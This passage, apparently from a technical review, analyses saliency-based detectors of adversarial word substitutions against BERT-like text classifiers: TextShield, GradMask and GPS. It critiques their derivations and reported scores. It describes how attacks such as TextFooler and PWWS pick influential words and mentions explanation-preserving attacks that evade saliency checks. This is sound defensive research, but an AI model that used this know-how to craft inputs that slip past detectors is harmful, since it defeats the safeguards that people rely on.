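where xᵢ is the output of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection and zⱼ is the total input to neuron j. An input that supplied 30% of the total thus receives 30% of the relevance. The sum stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the network's constant terms absorb. In a text classifier, as *What is relevant in a text document?* explains, each input variable gets one value per label, and its sign shows whether the input counts for or against that label. AWI discards the sign.

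Shen and colleagues write that LRP overcomes saturation by comparing the input with a neutral reference input, such as zero embeddings. That describes Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT. Bach and colleagues state that LRP needs no point other than the input. The mistake may come from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which describes LRP and DeepLIFT together as methods that use a baseline.

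The mix-up matters because the original LRP does not overcome saturation. Shrikumar and colleagues report that, apart from safeguards against division by very small numbers, its rules give the gradient multiplied by the input, up to a scaling factor. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, states that this holds when the network's activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is. In the saturated example the gradient is zero, so the product is also zero. Shen and colleagues also describe the vanilla gradient as scaled by the input's value, though their formula omits this factor. If they did apply it, two of their four methods would be nearly the same.

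Integrated gradients do solve the problem. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method that gives credit to saturated inputs. They also wanted one that treats two networks alike if they produce the same output for every input, which LRP and DeepLIFT can fail to do. Their method starts from a baseline X′, for text usually all-zero embeddings, and moves in a straight line to the actual input X, adding up the gradients on the way:

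IG(w) = (w − w′) × ∫₀¹ ∂P(y | X′ + α(X − X′)) / ∂w dα,

where w′ is the word's embedding in the baseline. In the small example, a and b grow together from 0 to 1. The score rises during the first half of the path and is flat during the second, so each word has a gradient of 1 for half the path and receives 0.5. The two values add up to 1, exactly the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general.

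The formula that Shen and colleagues print is different. It moves one word from zero to its actual embedding and holds all the other words at their actual values. If b stays at 1 while a grows from 0 to 1, the score is 1 throughout and "worst" receives nothing. When only one word moves, the values summed over its embedding equal

P(y | X) − P(y | X with the word's embedding set to zero).

As printed, this method amounts to hiding one word at a time, which is close to what WDR does. The table gives the values of a and b for each method.

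| Method | a = 0.5, b = 0.2 | a = 1, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients, original | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, as printed for TextShield | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0 and 0 |

### Why saliency might reveal an attack

Shen and colleagues argue that attacks move the most salient words furthest, so saliency should help to detect them. They imagine an attacker who wants the classifier to change its label from y to k. The attacker lowers a loss L, a number that is small when the classifier favours k. A gradient step of size η moves a word's embedding from w to

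w* = w − η × ∂L/∂w.

If the loss depends on the word only through the probability of y, the chain rule splits the derivative in two:

w* = w − η × ∂L/∂P(y | X) × r(w, y).

The middle factor is the same for every word in the sentence, so the distance a word moves is proportional to the size of its saliency. This is the result Shen and colleagues want.

With two labels, the loss could be −ln(1 − P(y | X)), which makes the middle factor 1/(1 − P(y | X)). If the classifier gives y a probability of 0.9, the factor is 10. Suppose η is 0.01 and each embedding is a single number. A word with saliency 0.5 moves by −0.05, and a word with saliency −0.05 moves by +0.005, a tenth as far.

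In their last line, Shen and colleagues replace r(w, y) with its absolute value and give no reason. The less salient word would then move by −0.005 instead of +0.005, which would raise the probability of y, the opposite of what the attacker wants. The claim about distance still holds, since the length of a step does not depend on its direction. But it concerns the length of the whole gradient, whereas AWI uses the average over the gradient's dimensions, which can be zero even for a word that moves a long way. With more than two labels, the probability of y also no longer determines the probability of k, so the step for a loss that targets k normally depends on the saliency for k.

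The derivation also treats embeddings as continuous, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A real attacker has to choose an existing word, so the distance depends on which synonyms exist.

A further premise is that the attacker takes gradient steps. None of the four attacks in their tests does so, as all of them see only the classifier's output. Even the gradient attack that Shen and colleagues cite doesn't fit. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes an input by

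ε × sign(gradient).

Only the sign of the gradient matters, so every number with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount ε, however salient it is. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a variant that uses the raw gradient, the fast gradient value method, and the derivation does fit that variant.

A better argument comes from Simonyan and colleagues' interpretation of the gradient as showing where a small change has a large effect. An attacker who can change only a few words should pick the words with the largest effect, and TextFooler and PWWS do roughly that when they rank words. This supports the claim that attackers choose salient words, but not the claim that those words move furthest.

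The most serious gap in the derivation is that no step connects the saliency it uses to the saliency the detector computes. The derivation uses the saliency of words in the benign sentence for the correct label. The detector receives the altered sentence and computes saliency for the label the classifier predicts, which is wrong after a successful attack. Shen and colleagues use the same symbol for both labels, which makes the switch easy to miss.

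One attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly" in a film review, which shows how far the two can differ. Mosca and colleagues measured influence by hiding words, not with gradients, but the comparison is still useful. In the benign review, the logit for "negative" exceeded the logit for "positive" by 6.89. Hiding "sick" reduced the gap only to 6.76, yet the attack replaced this word. In the altered review, "positive" led by 4.02, and hiding "silly" put "negative" ahead by 2.75. The substitute thus affected the gap about 50 times as much as the original word had. The altered word did become influential here, where a detector could measure it, but the derivation gives no reason to expect that, so only experiments can show how often it happens.

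### How the detector works

For each incoming sentence, the detector goes through four steps:

1. The victim classifier labels the sentence.
2. Each of the four methods computes the AWI of every word for every label. This produces four matrices with 128 rows, one per token, and one column per label. For AG News, with its four topics, a matrix contains 512 numbers.
3. Each matrix goes to its own LSTM, which processes the rows in order. A method and its LSTM together form a sub-detector.
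4. A combiner merges the outputs of the four LSTMs and decides whether the sentence is adversarial.

Shen and colleagues describe the last two steps in two ways. In the main text, each LSTM receives only the column for the predicted label and outputs a verdict, and a linear layer combines the four verdicts. In the appendix, each LSTM receives the whole matrix and outputs its hidden state of 128 numbers, and a two-layer network combines the four hidden states. The appendix also gives the combiner's input size as 128, but four lists of 128 make 512. Anyone rebuilding the detector would have to choose between these versions. For a vanilla gradient with two labels, the choice of columns makes no difference, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the two gradients are therefore equal and opposite, with the same absolute values. With four topics, the other columns could show which label the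 sentence might have had before the attack.

The detector pads or cuts every text to 128 tokens. IMDB reviews average more than 200 words, so it drops a large part of many reviews. If the victim classifier reads the whole review, the detector has no direct measurement of any swap after the cutoff. Shen and colleagues do not say whether they also shortened the classifier's input.

The LSTMs receive importance values but no words, so they cannot recognise a rare or badly fitting synonym. They have to learn what the values look like in an adversarial sentence. One possible pattern is that a few words stand out from the rest. Another is that all the values are high, which can happen simply because the classifier is unsure. With two labels, the gradient of a probability P equals

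P(1 − P) × the gradient of the difference between the two logits.

In the romantic comedy example, RoBERTa was 99.9% sure of its label before the attack and 56.3% sure afterwards, so the factor P(1 − P) rises from 0.001 to 0.246. If the logits were equally sensitive to the words in both versions, every saliency in the altered sentence would be about 246 times as large. Attacks usually stop at the first change of label, when the classifier is probably still unsure, so the detector might catch many adversarial sentences without locating the altered words. Shen and colleagues do not compare their detector with one that uses only the classifier's confidence, so their results do not show how much the word-by-word pattern adds. Simonyan and colleagues avoided the factor P(1 − P) by taking the gradient of the raw class score instead of the probability.

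To train the detector, Shen and colleagues collected 2,000 successful adversarial sentences per class, drawn equally from several attacks, and added the same number of benign sentences. Using more than 2,000 adversarial sentences per class barely improved the detector. A task with two labels therefore had 8,000 sentences in total. They used 70% for training, 20% for choosing the best version and 10% for testing. They trained the LSTMs and the combiner together, which took about an hour on one graphics card.

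Shen and colleagues left the attack under test out of the detector's training data. To test the detector on GA, for example, they trained it on IGA, PWWS and TextFooler. This is stricter than training and testing on the same attack, but GA and IGA closely resemble each other, as do PWWS and TextFooler, so a detector tested on one of these four attacks has already been trained on a very similar one. For a supplementary test on BERT-Attack, the training data did include that attack's own sentences.

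The detector took about 60 milliseconds for a batch of eight sentences, compared with 20 to 30 for BERT alone. That is surprisingly fast, because Sundararajan and colleagues found that integrated gradients usually need between 20 and 300 gradient computations per input, each involving at least one full run through the classifier. Shen and colleagues do not report how many they used, but the short running time suggests very few, which would make their integrated gradients only rough approximations.

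### Detection scores on BERT

Shen and colleagues tested the detector on BERT classifiers for three datasets, with 1,000 adversarial sentences for each combination of dataset and attack. The table shows the detector's F1 scores, with the scores they report for WDR in brackets.

| Attack | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 92.2% (90.1%) | 92.7% (89.2%) | 91.8% (89.2%) |
| IGA | 89.9% (85.7%) | 92.0% (87.5%) | 91.0% (87.1%) |
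| GA | 92.9% (88.4%) | 91.8% (88.0%) | 91.2% (87.2%) |
| TextFooler | 95.1% (94.0%) | 96.6% (95.0%) | 97.5% (95.9%) |

TextShield's F1 ranged from 89.9% to 97.5% and its recall from 90.0% to 98.3%. If the test sets contained as many benign as adversarial sentences, its false positive rates were roughly 3% to 11%. TextFooler was the easiest attack for both TextShield and WDR to detect on every dataset. Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks are not harder to detect. They call TextFooler much stronger than IGA, but in their IMDB results IGA lowered BERT's accuracy to 24.5% and TextFooler only to 28.0%.

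The paper reports that the saliency detector beat the best baseline in 11 of the 12 tests, with an average gain of 3.74 points of F1. Its F1 was higher in all 12, and the exception is in recall, where WDR caught 97.0% of the TextFooler sentences on AG News and the saliency detector 96.6%. The 3.74 figure looks like an arithmetic error. The 12 gains over WDR add up to 37.4 points, which averages 3.12, but dividing by ten instead of 12 gives exactly 3.74. Against the better baseline in each test, the average gain is 2.95 points, because FGWS did better than WDR on Yelp under PWWS, scoring 91.2%, 0.6 points behind the saliency detector.

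The baseline figures need more caution than the average. Shen and colleagues say they took the WDR and FGWS results from the original papers. They list an F1 of 86.0% and a recall of 77.6% for FGWS under TextFooler on both AG News and IMDB. Mosca and colleagues report those numbers for IMDB, but 87.0% and 79.4% for AG News. Someone probably copied the IMDB row for AG News. The error is harmless because the saliency detector is still eight points ahead.

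More importantly, Mosca and colleagues ran most of their tests on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and never tested GA, so the WDR figures for GA must come from somewhere else. They did test WDR on BERT in four of the combinations that Shen and colleagues report.

| Test on BERT | Saliency detector | WDR, from Shen and colleagues | WDR, from Mosca and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, PWWS | 92.2% | 90.1% | 92.5% |
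| IMDB, PWWS | 92.7% | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| Yelp, PWWS | 91.8% | 89.2% | 89.4% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 97.5% | 95.9% | 95.9% |

With the figures from Mosca and colleagues, the saliency detector's average lead in these four tests shrinks from about 2.5 points to 1.0, and the two detectors are nearly equal on AG News and IMDB. Mosca and colleagues trained WDR on PWWS, the attack used in three of the four tests, while Shen and colleagues left PWWS out of their training data. That gave WDR an advantage, but its training set had at most 3,000 sentences, all from tests on DistilBERT. The saliency detector is probably at least as accurate as WDR, but a lead of three or four points is not well established.

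### What each method contributes

Shen and colleagues removed the four sub-detectors one at a time to see whether each was useful. They used a convolutional network on AG News and measured the accuracy of the whole TextShield pipeline, including the corrector, on adversarial sentences, rather than the detector's F1. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Removed | TextFooler | PWWS | GA | IGA | Average |
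|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 8.9 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 7.4 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.8 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 6.6 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| All four | 34.8 | 29.6 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 35.4 |

Of the four saliency methods, the vanilla gradient, which is the oldest and simplest, contributes most to detection. Shen and colleagues rank LRP second, integrated gradients third and guided backpropagation last. However, the averages for these three are in the opposite order and within 0.2 points of one another, which is too close to support any ranking.

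The cause of the drops is also unclear. Shen and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the combiner after each removal. A combiner trained on four inputs might do badly with three even if the missing one carried little information of its own. They also do not report how well the vanilla gradient performs alone, which would show more directly whether a defender needs the other methods.

The last row is hard to interpret. The full pipeline has an accuracy of 86.8% under TextFooler, so a drop of 34.8 points leaves 52.0%, compared with 30.0% for the undefended classifier. With no sub-detectors, the pipeline could flag nothing, which should lower accuracy to 30.0%, or it could send every sentence to the corrector, which should hardly lower accuracy on adversarial sentences. The result matches neither case, and Shen and colleagues don't explain what the pipeline did.

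### Attacks on characters and whole sentences

Shen and colleagues also tested the detector on attacks that do more than swap words. The Visual attack changes the appearance of individual characters, PAWS scrambles word order, and T3 generates altered sentences with a neural network. The table shows the saliency detector's F1 on BERT, with WDR's F1 in brackets.

| Attack | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
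|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 84.9% (80.0%) | 84.9% (80.6%) | 85.1% (81.7%) |
| PAWS | 80.9% (73.4%) | 80.3% (75.3%) | 80.4% (77.2%) |
| T3 | 76.9% (73.0%) | 81.4% (74.7%) | 80.1% (75.0%) |

The saliency detector's average F1 fell from 92.9% on word substitutions to 85.0% on Visual and 80.0% on the two sentence-level attacks. WDR's F1 fell further, so the saliency detector's average lead grew to 4.9 points. Shen and colleagues suggest that sentence-level attacks are harder to detect because their more complicated changes affect the meaning of the whole sentence. The results for Visual fit Mosca and colleagues' expectation that their own method would work to some extent on misspellings, since a misspelt word must still have a large effect on the prediction for the attack to succeed. An attack that rearranges a sentence may not concentrate its effect in a few words, which makes it harder to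 detect by measuring the importance of each word.

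## Whether saliency marks the altered words

TextShield's design depends on three claims: attackers alter salient words, the altered words are salient for the new wrong label, and benign sentences show a different pattern. A detector can succeed whenever benign and adversarial sentences differ, even if it cannot tell which words the attacker changed. A corrector that replaces the most salient words works only if the altered words are among them. Experiments give some support to all three claims, but the support is weak for short texts, and one detector works fairly well even when it examines random words.

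### Which words attackers choose

Most word-substitution attacks, including TextFooler and PWWS, search for influential words by design. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) ranks words for its own word-level attack the same way TextFooler does. A2T, a 2021 attack, chooses words with a gradient-based search, which is close to the saliency that TextShield computes.

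These attacks change more than the most influential word, though. On AG News, TextFooler changed 22% of the words in its attacks on BERT, or about nine in an item of average length. The ninth word in the attacker's ranking may have little influence of its own. GA does not rank words at all. An adversarial sentence therefore usually contains some altered words that were salient in the benign version and others that were not.

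### Whether the substitutes are salient

The attacker ranks words by their influence on the correct label, but the defender sees only the incorrect label the model predicts after the attack. *RTD-Guard* calls this mismatch a label shift and argues that it severely degrades detectors that rely on word importance.

With two labels, a word's gradient has the same size for both, so the change of label alone cannot affect a gradient ranking. But the sentence has changed, so the defender measures the saliency of "tough" and "silly", where the attacker measured that of "worst" and "sick". The objection therefore depends on whether the substitutes are influential in the altered sentence, which experiments can test.

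Moon, Joty and Chi (2022), in *GradMask*, built a detector that depends on this directly. GradMask works as follows:

1. The victim classifier labels the text X. Call the predicted label c.
2. A backward pass computes the gradient of the loss for c with respect to each token's embedding. The token's saliency is the length of this gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared derivatives.
3. GradMask masks the most salient tokens, between one and three in the tests, to produce Xᵐ.
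4. It computes the same score as RTD-Guard, the squared change in the probability of c, here called w, and flags the text if w exceeds a threshold.

The two detectors choose the tokens differently, and RTD-Guard uses ELECTRA to do so. Taking the length of the gradient also prevents positive and negative derivatives from cancelling, as they can when TextShield averages them.

Moon and colleagues measured the share of altered tokens that were among the five GradMask ranked highest. With RoBERTa as the victim classifier, the share was 72.0% on IMDB and 48.9% on AG News. With DistilBERT, it was 48.2% and 31.8%. Five random tokens would include about 3% of the altered tokens in a review, which the tests cut to 200 tokens, and about 12% in a news item. The altered words are clearly more salient than most words, but GradMask still misses many of them. Some misses are unavoidable because heavily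 altered news items contain more than five altered words.

Hiding words instead of computing gradients gives similar results. Mosca and colleagues found that their WDR detector relied mainly on the first three scores in its sorted list. They suggest this is because replacing two or three words is enough to fool the classifier on most sentences.

GradMask had a lower AUC against A2T than against TextFooler in all nine combinations of classifier and dataset that Moon and colleagues tested. If substitutes simply inherited the saliency of the words they replaced, A2T should be the easiest attack for GradMask to detect, since both use gradients. For RoBERTa on AG News, AUC was 83.5% against A2T and 96.5% against TextFooler. However, A2T succeeded on only 13% of its attempts there, probably only on texts that RoBERTa already classified with low confidence. Masking would also strongly affect RoBERTa's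 output on the benign versions of those texts, which were included in the test.

The scores in *RTD-Guard* suggest that the label shift does limited harm in practice. GradMask's AUC ranged from 93.7% to 98.2% across the 12 settings and averaged two points below RTD-Guard's.

For one unusual kind of classifier, there is even a proof that some substitutes must be influential. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, studied classifiers that make many copies of a text, hide a random 80% of the words in each, label the copies and return the most common label. They define the importance of a word in a text of d words as

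(1/d) × the share of copies containing the word that receive the returned label.

A copy that contains none of the altered words is the same before and after the attack, so its vote cannot change. An attacker can change the result only through copies that include an altered word, which tends to raise the importance of those words for the new label. From this, Wang and Jia derive a minimum number of altered words that must appear among the e most important words. The guarantee weakens as the attacker changes more words.

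Ordinary classifiers have no such guarantee. Wang and Jia describe "explanation-preserving" attacks, which change the label but keep the explanation the same, so the altered words can have low relevance. The attacks in the GradMask tests did not try to preserve the explanation, so the high detection rates apply to attackers who don't try to hide their changes from a saliency method.

### Salient words in benign sentences

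In a benign film review, the most salient words may be the adjectives that carry its meaning, and masking them could lower the classifier's confidence as masking an attacker's substitutes would. *RTD-Guard* calls this "signal entanglement". It reports that as more words are masked, GradMask's F1 drops notably, mainly because it wrongly flags more benign sentences, while RTD-Guard's F1 stays stable or improves.

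Moon and colleagues found no general decline when they masked up to three tokens. The table shows their average w for RoBERTa, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Masked tokens | IMDB, adversarial | IMDB, benign | AG News, adversarial | AG News, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.028 | 0.251 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.537 | 0.038 | 0.472 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.598 | 0.043 | 0.508 | 0.038 |

The gap between adversarial and benign texts grows with each additional mask. Under the PWWS attack, the false positive rate at 95% recall fell from 14.3% with one mask to 8.6% with three on IMDB, and from 13.9% to 9.3% on AG News.

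The benign values vary widely around their averages, however. With three masks on IMDB, the standard deviation of w is 0.189, more than four times the average. If one benign review in 20 lost nearly all its confidence and the others lost none, the average and standard deviation would be almost the same as these. The objection in *RTD-Guard* may therefore hold for only a small share of benign reviews.

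The number of masks probably explains much of the disagreement between the two papers. Wang and Jia deleted the 10% of words that their method ranked as most important, around 20 words in an average IMDB review, and counted how often the label changed.

| Texts | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 36.5% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| Attacked with TextFooler | 68.0% | 98.0% | 90.5% |

Their classifier votes over masked copies, so the figures may not hold for an ordinary BERT. Still, a detector that flagged every text whose label changed in this test would flag 60% of benign IMDB reviews. The choice of threshold may also matter, because more masks tend to raise w for benign texts too, so a threshold set for one mask can be too low for five. Moon and colleagues used measures that allow a new threshold for each number of masks.

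The objection is strongest for short texts. On SST-2, where sentences average 20 words, GradMask had to wrongly flag at least 38.5% of benign sentences to catch 95% of PWWS attacks on RoBERTa, no matter how many tokens it masked. On MR, another collection of short film reviews, its AUC for detecting TextFooler attacks on DistilBERT was 53.9%, barely better than guessing.

Another experiment is hard to reconcile with the objection. In 100 benign texts and their 100 adversarial versions, Moon and colleagues masked every token in turn and kept the largest change. On benign AG News items, the average w was 0.41, compared with about 0.03 when they chose the token by its gradient. Taken at face value, this means that many benign items contain a word that the prediction depends on, but the gradient usually points to a different one. GradMask would then avoid many false alarms, but only because its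 ranking is a poor guide to which words matter in a benign text. The result is surprising because WDR also hides every word in turn and works well on AG News.

The same paper compares saliency with the classifier's confidence alone, a comparison that Shen and colleagues left out. The confidence baseline, called maximum softmax probability, flags a text if the probability of the predicted label is low. The table shows both detectors' results for PWWS attacks on RoBERTa.

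| Dataset | AUC, confidence alone | AUC, GradMask | False positives at 95% recall, confidence alone | False positives at 95% recall, GradMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92.2% | 95.4% | 34.4% | 8.6% |
| AG News | 94.4% | 95.7% | 24.6% | 9.3% |
| SST-2 | 87.9% | 85.5% | 58.9% | 38.5% |

Confidence alone separates adversarial from benign texts nearly as well as masking salient words does, measured by AUC, and slightly better on SST-2. Masking mainly helps a defender who wants to catch almost every attack without flagging a quarter or more of the benign texts. The confidence baseline calls for some caution because Moon and colleagues list an average maximum probability of 49.6% for adversarial IMDB reviews, which is impossible with two labels, since the larger probability must be at least 50%.

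### GPS and the effect of random words

Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), the detector that Tuck and Verma presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, also masks salient words. It does not watch the classifier's confidence, however, but the way the classifier represents the whole text. GPS first averages the vectors that the classifier's last layer produces for the tokens, which gives a single embedding e for the text. It ranks the words by importance and masks the top 20 one at a time. For each masked word k, it computes the sensitivity

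s(k) = 1 − cos(e, eₖ),

where eₖ is the embedding of the text with that word masked. The value is 0 if the embedding keeps its direction and grows as the direction changes.

In an example from the extended version of the paper, an attack changes "The film was severely awful" to "The film was severely terrible". Tuck and Verma give sensitivities of 0.010 for "film", 0.012 for "severely" and 0.028 for "terrible". In the benign sentence, "awful" has a sensitivity of 0.014.

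GPS then records two numbers for each word, its sensitivity and its importance, with zeros for words outside the top 20. A BiLSTM, a pair of LSTMs that read a sequence, one forward and one backward, takes these numbers in word order and classifies the text as adversarial or benign.

Tuck and Verma compared four ways of choosing the 20 words. The first uses the length of the gradient, summed over the parts of a word. The second, attention rollout, follows the weights with which a transformer combines information from different tokens. The third, Grad-SAM, multiplies such weights by their gradients, and the fourth picks words at random. Tuck and Verma tested these methods with RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a related classifier, on IMDB, AG News and Yelp. The attacks were TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, which makes small spelling changes. For each combination, they trained GPS on 5,000 texts,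 half of them adversarial, and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The table gives the sensitivity of adversarial texts relative to benign ones, followed by average detection accuracy under each attack.

| Choice of words | Sensitivity ratio | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.93 | 83.2% | 89.4% | 92.9% |
| Grad-SAM | 1.84 | 79.6% | 85.1% | 89.3% |
| Attention rollout | 1.91 | 72.5% | 79.3% | 85.4% |
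| Random | 1.88 | 71.0% | 78.3% | 83.4% |

Masking a word shifts an adversarial text about 1.9 times as much as a benign one, and it hardly matters how GPS chooses the word. If it chooses 20 words at random from a long review, the attacker will not have altered most of them, so the whole text seems to be unstable. Tuck and Verma write that altered words are disproportionately sensitive, but their averages combine altered and unaltered words, so they offer little evidence for this apart from the example with "terrible". A simpler explanation is that the attack leaves the text close to the boundary between two labels, where removing almost any word moves its embedding noticeably.

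Choosing words by gradient ranking gives accuracy an average of 11 points higher than choosing them at random. The ranking also finds the altered words well. On Yelp with RoBERTa, the top 20 words included over 80% of the altered ones when the attack had changed between one and six words. Recall was lower for more heavily altered texts, and the altered words were harder to find in IMDB than in the other datasets.

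To test whether locating the altered words explains the accuracy, Tuck and Verma scored each ranking with NDCG, a measure that gives more credit for an altered word near the top:

NDCG = Σ 1/log₂(i + 1) ÷ the highest possible sum,

where i runs over the positions of the altered words in the top 20. A single altered word scores 1 in first place and 0.5 in third. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between NDCG and detection accuracy, with 24 results for each attack. The correlation was 0.655 for BERT-Attack and 0.517 for TextFooler. For DeepWordBug it was −0.103, which is indistinguishable from zero. It also varied by dataset, from 0.903 on AG News and 0.723 on Yelp to a non-significant 0.255 on IMDB.

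The results on DeepWordBug show most clearly that a detector can recognise an attack without locating the altered words. On IMDB, GPS with random words detected this attack with 93.6% accuracy for RoBERTa and 92.9% for DeBERTa.

Even for word substitutions, gradient ranking may improve detection for some reason other than locating the altered words better. The BiLSTM receives importance scores as well as sensitivities, and all 20 importance scores are 1 when the words are chosen at random. With gradient ranking, the scores also reflect the classifier's confidence, because gradients are generally larger when the classifier is unsure. The gradient version could therefore detect some attacks from the size of the scores, regardless of which words it masks. Feeding the BiLSTM only the sensitivities would separate the two effects, but Tuck and Verma did not report such a test.

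With integrated gradients as a fifth ranking, GPS reached 82.3% accuracy on TextFooler attacks against RoBERTa with AG News, using 100 steps. The plain gradient reached 88.7% on the same combination. Tuck and Verma found that going from 10 to 100 steps raised F1 from 80.3% to 83.9% but barely improved NDCG, from 0.640 to 0.645. The plain gradient was also the most useful method in TextShield's ablation.

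Tuck and Verma summarise GPS's accuracy as over 85%. That is true of its average, 88.5%, but accuracy was lower in five of the six tests with BERT-Attack, and only 75.5% for DeBERTa on IMDB.

### TextShield's detector rebuilt

Tuck and Verma also tested TextShield's detector. No official code was available, so they rebuilt it from the description in the TextShield paper. The table shows the accuracy of their version, first with RoBERTa as the victim classifier, then with DeBERTa.

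| Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 89.3%, 88.3% | 84.6%, 84.0% | 88.3%, 87.8% |
| IMDB | 87.0%, 75.6% | 78.3%, 73.1% | 81.3%, 77.5% |
| Yelp | 84.9%, 91.7% | 83.2%, 82.6% | 87.4%, 90.2% |

GPS with gradient ranking was more accurate than TextShield in 14 of the 18 tests and tied with it in one. TextShield led in the other three, all on AG News, by at most 0.6 points.

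These results are well below the F1 scores of 89.9% to 97.5% that Shen and colleagues reported, but the two sets are not directly comparable. The original tests used BERT, and TextFooler was the only attack in both papers. Shen and colleagues trained on a mixture of other attacks, while Tuck and Verma generated training data for each attack separately. The rebuilt detector may also differ from the original, because the TextShield paper describes the inputs to the LSTMs and the combiner in two incompatible ways.

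Against TextFooler, the rebuilt version's accuracy was 6 to 21 points below the original F1 on the same dataset, even though training on the attack under test should have made its task easier. The difference between accuracy and F1 probably explains little of this gap, because the two are usually close when half the test set is adversarial and a detector produces about as many false alarms as misses. The original scores may depend on details that the paper does not specify, or on BERT being an easier classifier to defend.

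The rebuilt detector performed fairly well on datasets, models and attacks it wasn't trained on. Its F1 was 80.6% when it was trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB, and 84.8% in the other direction. Moving from RoBERTa to DeBERTa gave 82.2%, and the reverse gave 79.8%. When the attack changed, F1 ranged from 72.9% to 85.5%. The lowest score came from training on DeepWordBug's spelling changes and testing on BERT-Attack's substitutions. This was the only one of the ten transfers in which TextShield outperformed GPS, whose F1 fell to 64.9%.

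### Other detectors built on attribution

Attribution methods divide responsibility for a prediction among the parts of the input. One widely used method, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time. In the saturated example, either "worst" or "sick" alone raises the score from 0 to 1, so whichever of the two is added first gets all the credit. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each receives 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients.

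Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, used Shapley-based values to detect adversarial images several years before TextShield. They computed the values for the internal layers of an image classifier and trained a neural network to recognise the patterns that attacks produce. They report that the method is highly accurate and generalises well to other attacks. For text, the main obstacle is the number of queries needed to estimate the values, which can reach 1,000 or more for a single input, according to Wang and Jia.

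*Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)* (Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba, 2023) combines integrated gradients, attention maps and word frequencies in a detector. Its median F-score was 92% across four datasets and seven attacks on BERT and RoBERTa. Word frequency is a good signal even without saliency, so this result does not show how much the attribution contributes.

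Two detectors from 2025, both described by Tuck and Verma, rely more directly on importance scores. TextDefense flags a text by how spread out its words' importance scores are, and a method by Alhazmi and colleagues looks for signs of an attack in attribution scores. TextDefense depends on a difference in the overall pattern of scores, so it could in principle work without identifying any altered words.

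Gradients can also reduce computation in detectors that rely on another signal. In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) began with a detector that masks each word in turn and has a language model fill the gap. They found that many words made no difference to detection, so their improved version uses gradients to skip those words, which greatly reduces computation without making detection worse. The gradients need not rank the altered words highest for this purpose, as long as those words are not skipped.

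## What a detector's verdict says about the correct label

A detector's verdict does not prove that the classifier's label is right or wrong. A failed attack leaves an altered sentence with the correct label, and classifiers mislabel some unaltered sentences. In the IMDB tests by Shen and colleagues, BERT mislabelled 7.7% of unaltered reviews and correctly labelled 28.0% of reviews after TextFooler had attacked them. After flagging a sentence, a system can reject it, pass it to a person or look for another label. If there are only two labels, the system could switch to the other one. Judging by the published figures, this would probably work well against successful attacks.

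### Rejection and its costs

Rejecting flagged inputs is enough when a system doesn't need an answer for every input. A company that estimates average opinion from thousands of reviews loses little by discarding a few, and a web form can prompt the sender to rephrase. A spam filter can also use the flag to decide what to block. Since spammers reword messages to get them through, but hardly anyone rewords a harmless message to get it blocked, the filter could quarantine flagged messages that the classifier labels harmless and ignore flags on those it already labels spam.

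Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, agree that rejection is enough for many tasks, but not for reading road signs. A driverless car that discards an altered stop sign will not stop. If it instead stops at every sign it flags, it may stop in the middle of traffic because someone altered a speed limit sign. The car needs to know what the sign originally showed.

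*Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists three drawbacks of rejecting texts that a detector flags. False alarms turn away legitimate users. Attackers can flood the system with adversarial texts to deny service to everyone else. Platforms such as Wikipedia and GitHub cannot easily refuse an edit just because it looks suspicious.

The cost of false alarms is easy to estimate for TextShield's detector. Against TextFooler on IMDB, it had a recall of 98.0% and an F1 of 96.6%. If the test set contained 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 benign reviews, the detector caught 980 attacks and missed 20, so the number of false alarms, FP, must satisfy

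0.966 = (2 × 980) / (2 × 980 + 20 + FP).

This gives about 49 false alarms, a false positive rate of 4.9%. Rejecting flagged reviews would discard about one benign review in 20. Having people check them instead would save the benign reviews, but they would have to read the 980 attacks as well as the 49 false alarms.

### Switching to the other label

When an attack succeeds, the classifier's label is wrong by definition. If there are only two labels and the sentence has kept its meaning, the other label must be right. A defender could therefore use the detector alone, without a corrector, by flipping the label when the detector flags a sentence and keeping it otherwise.

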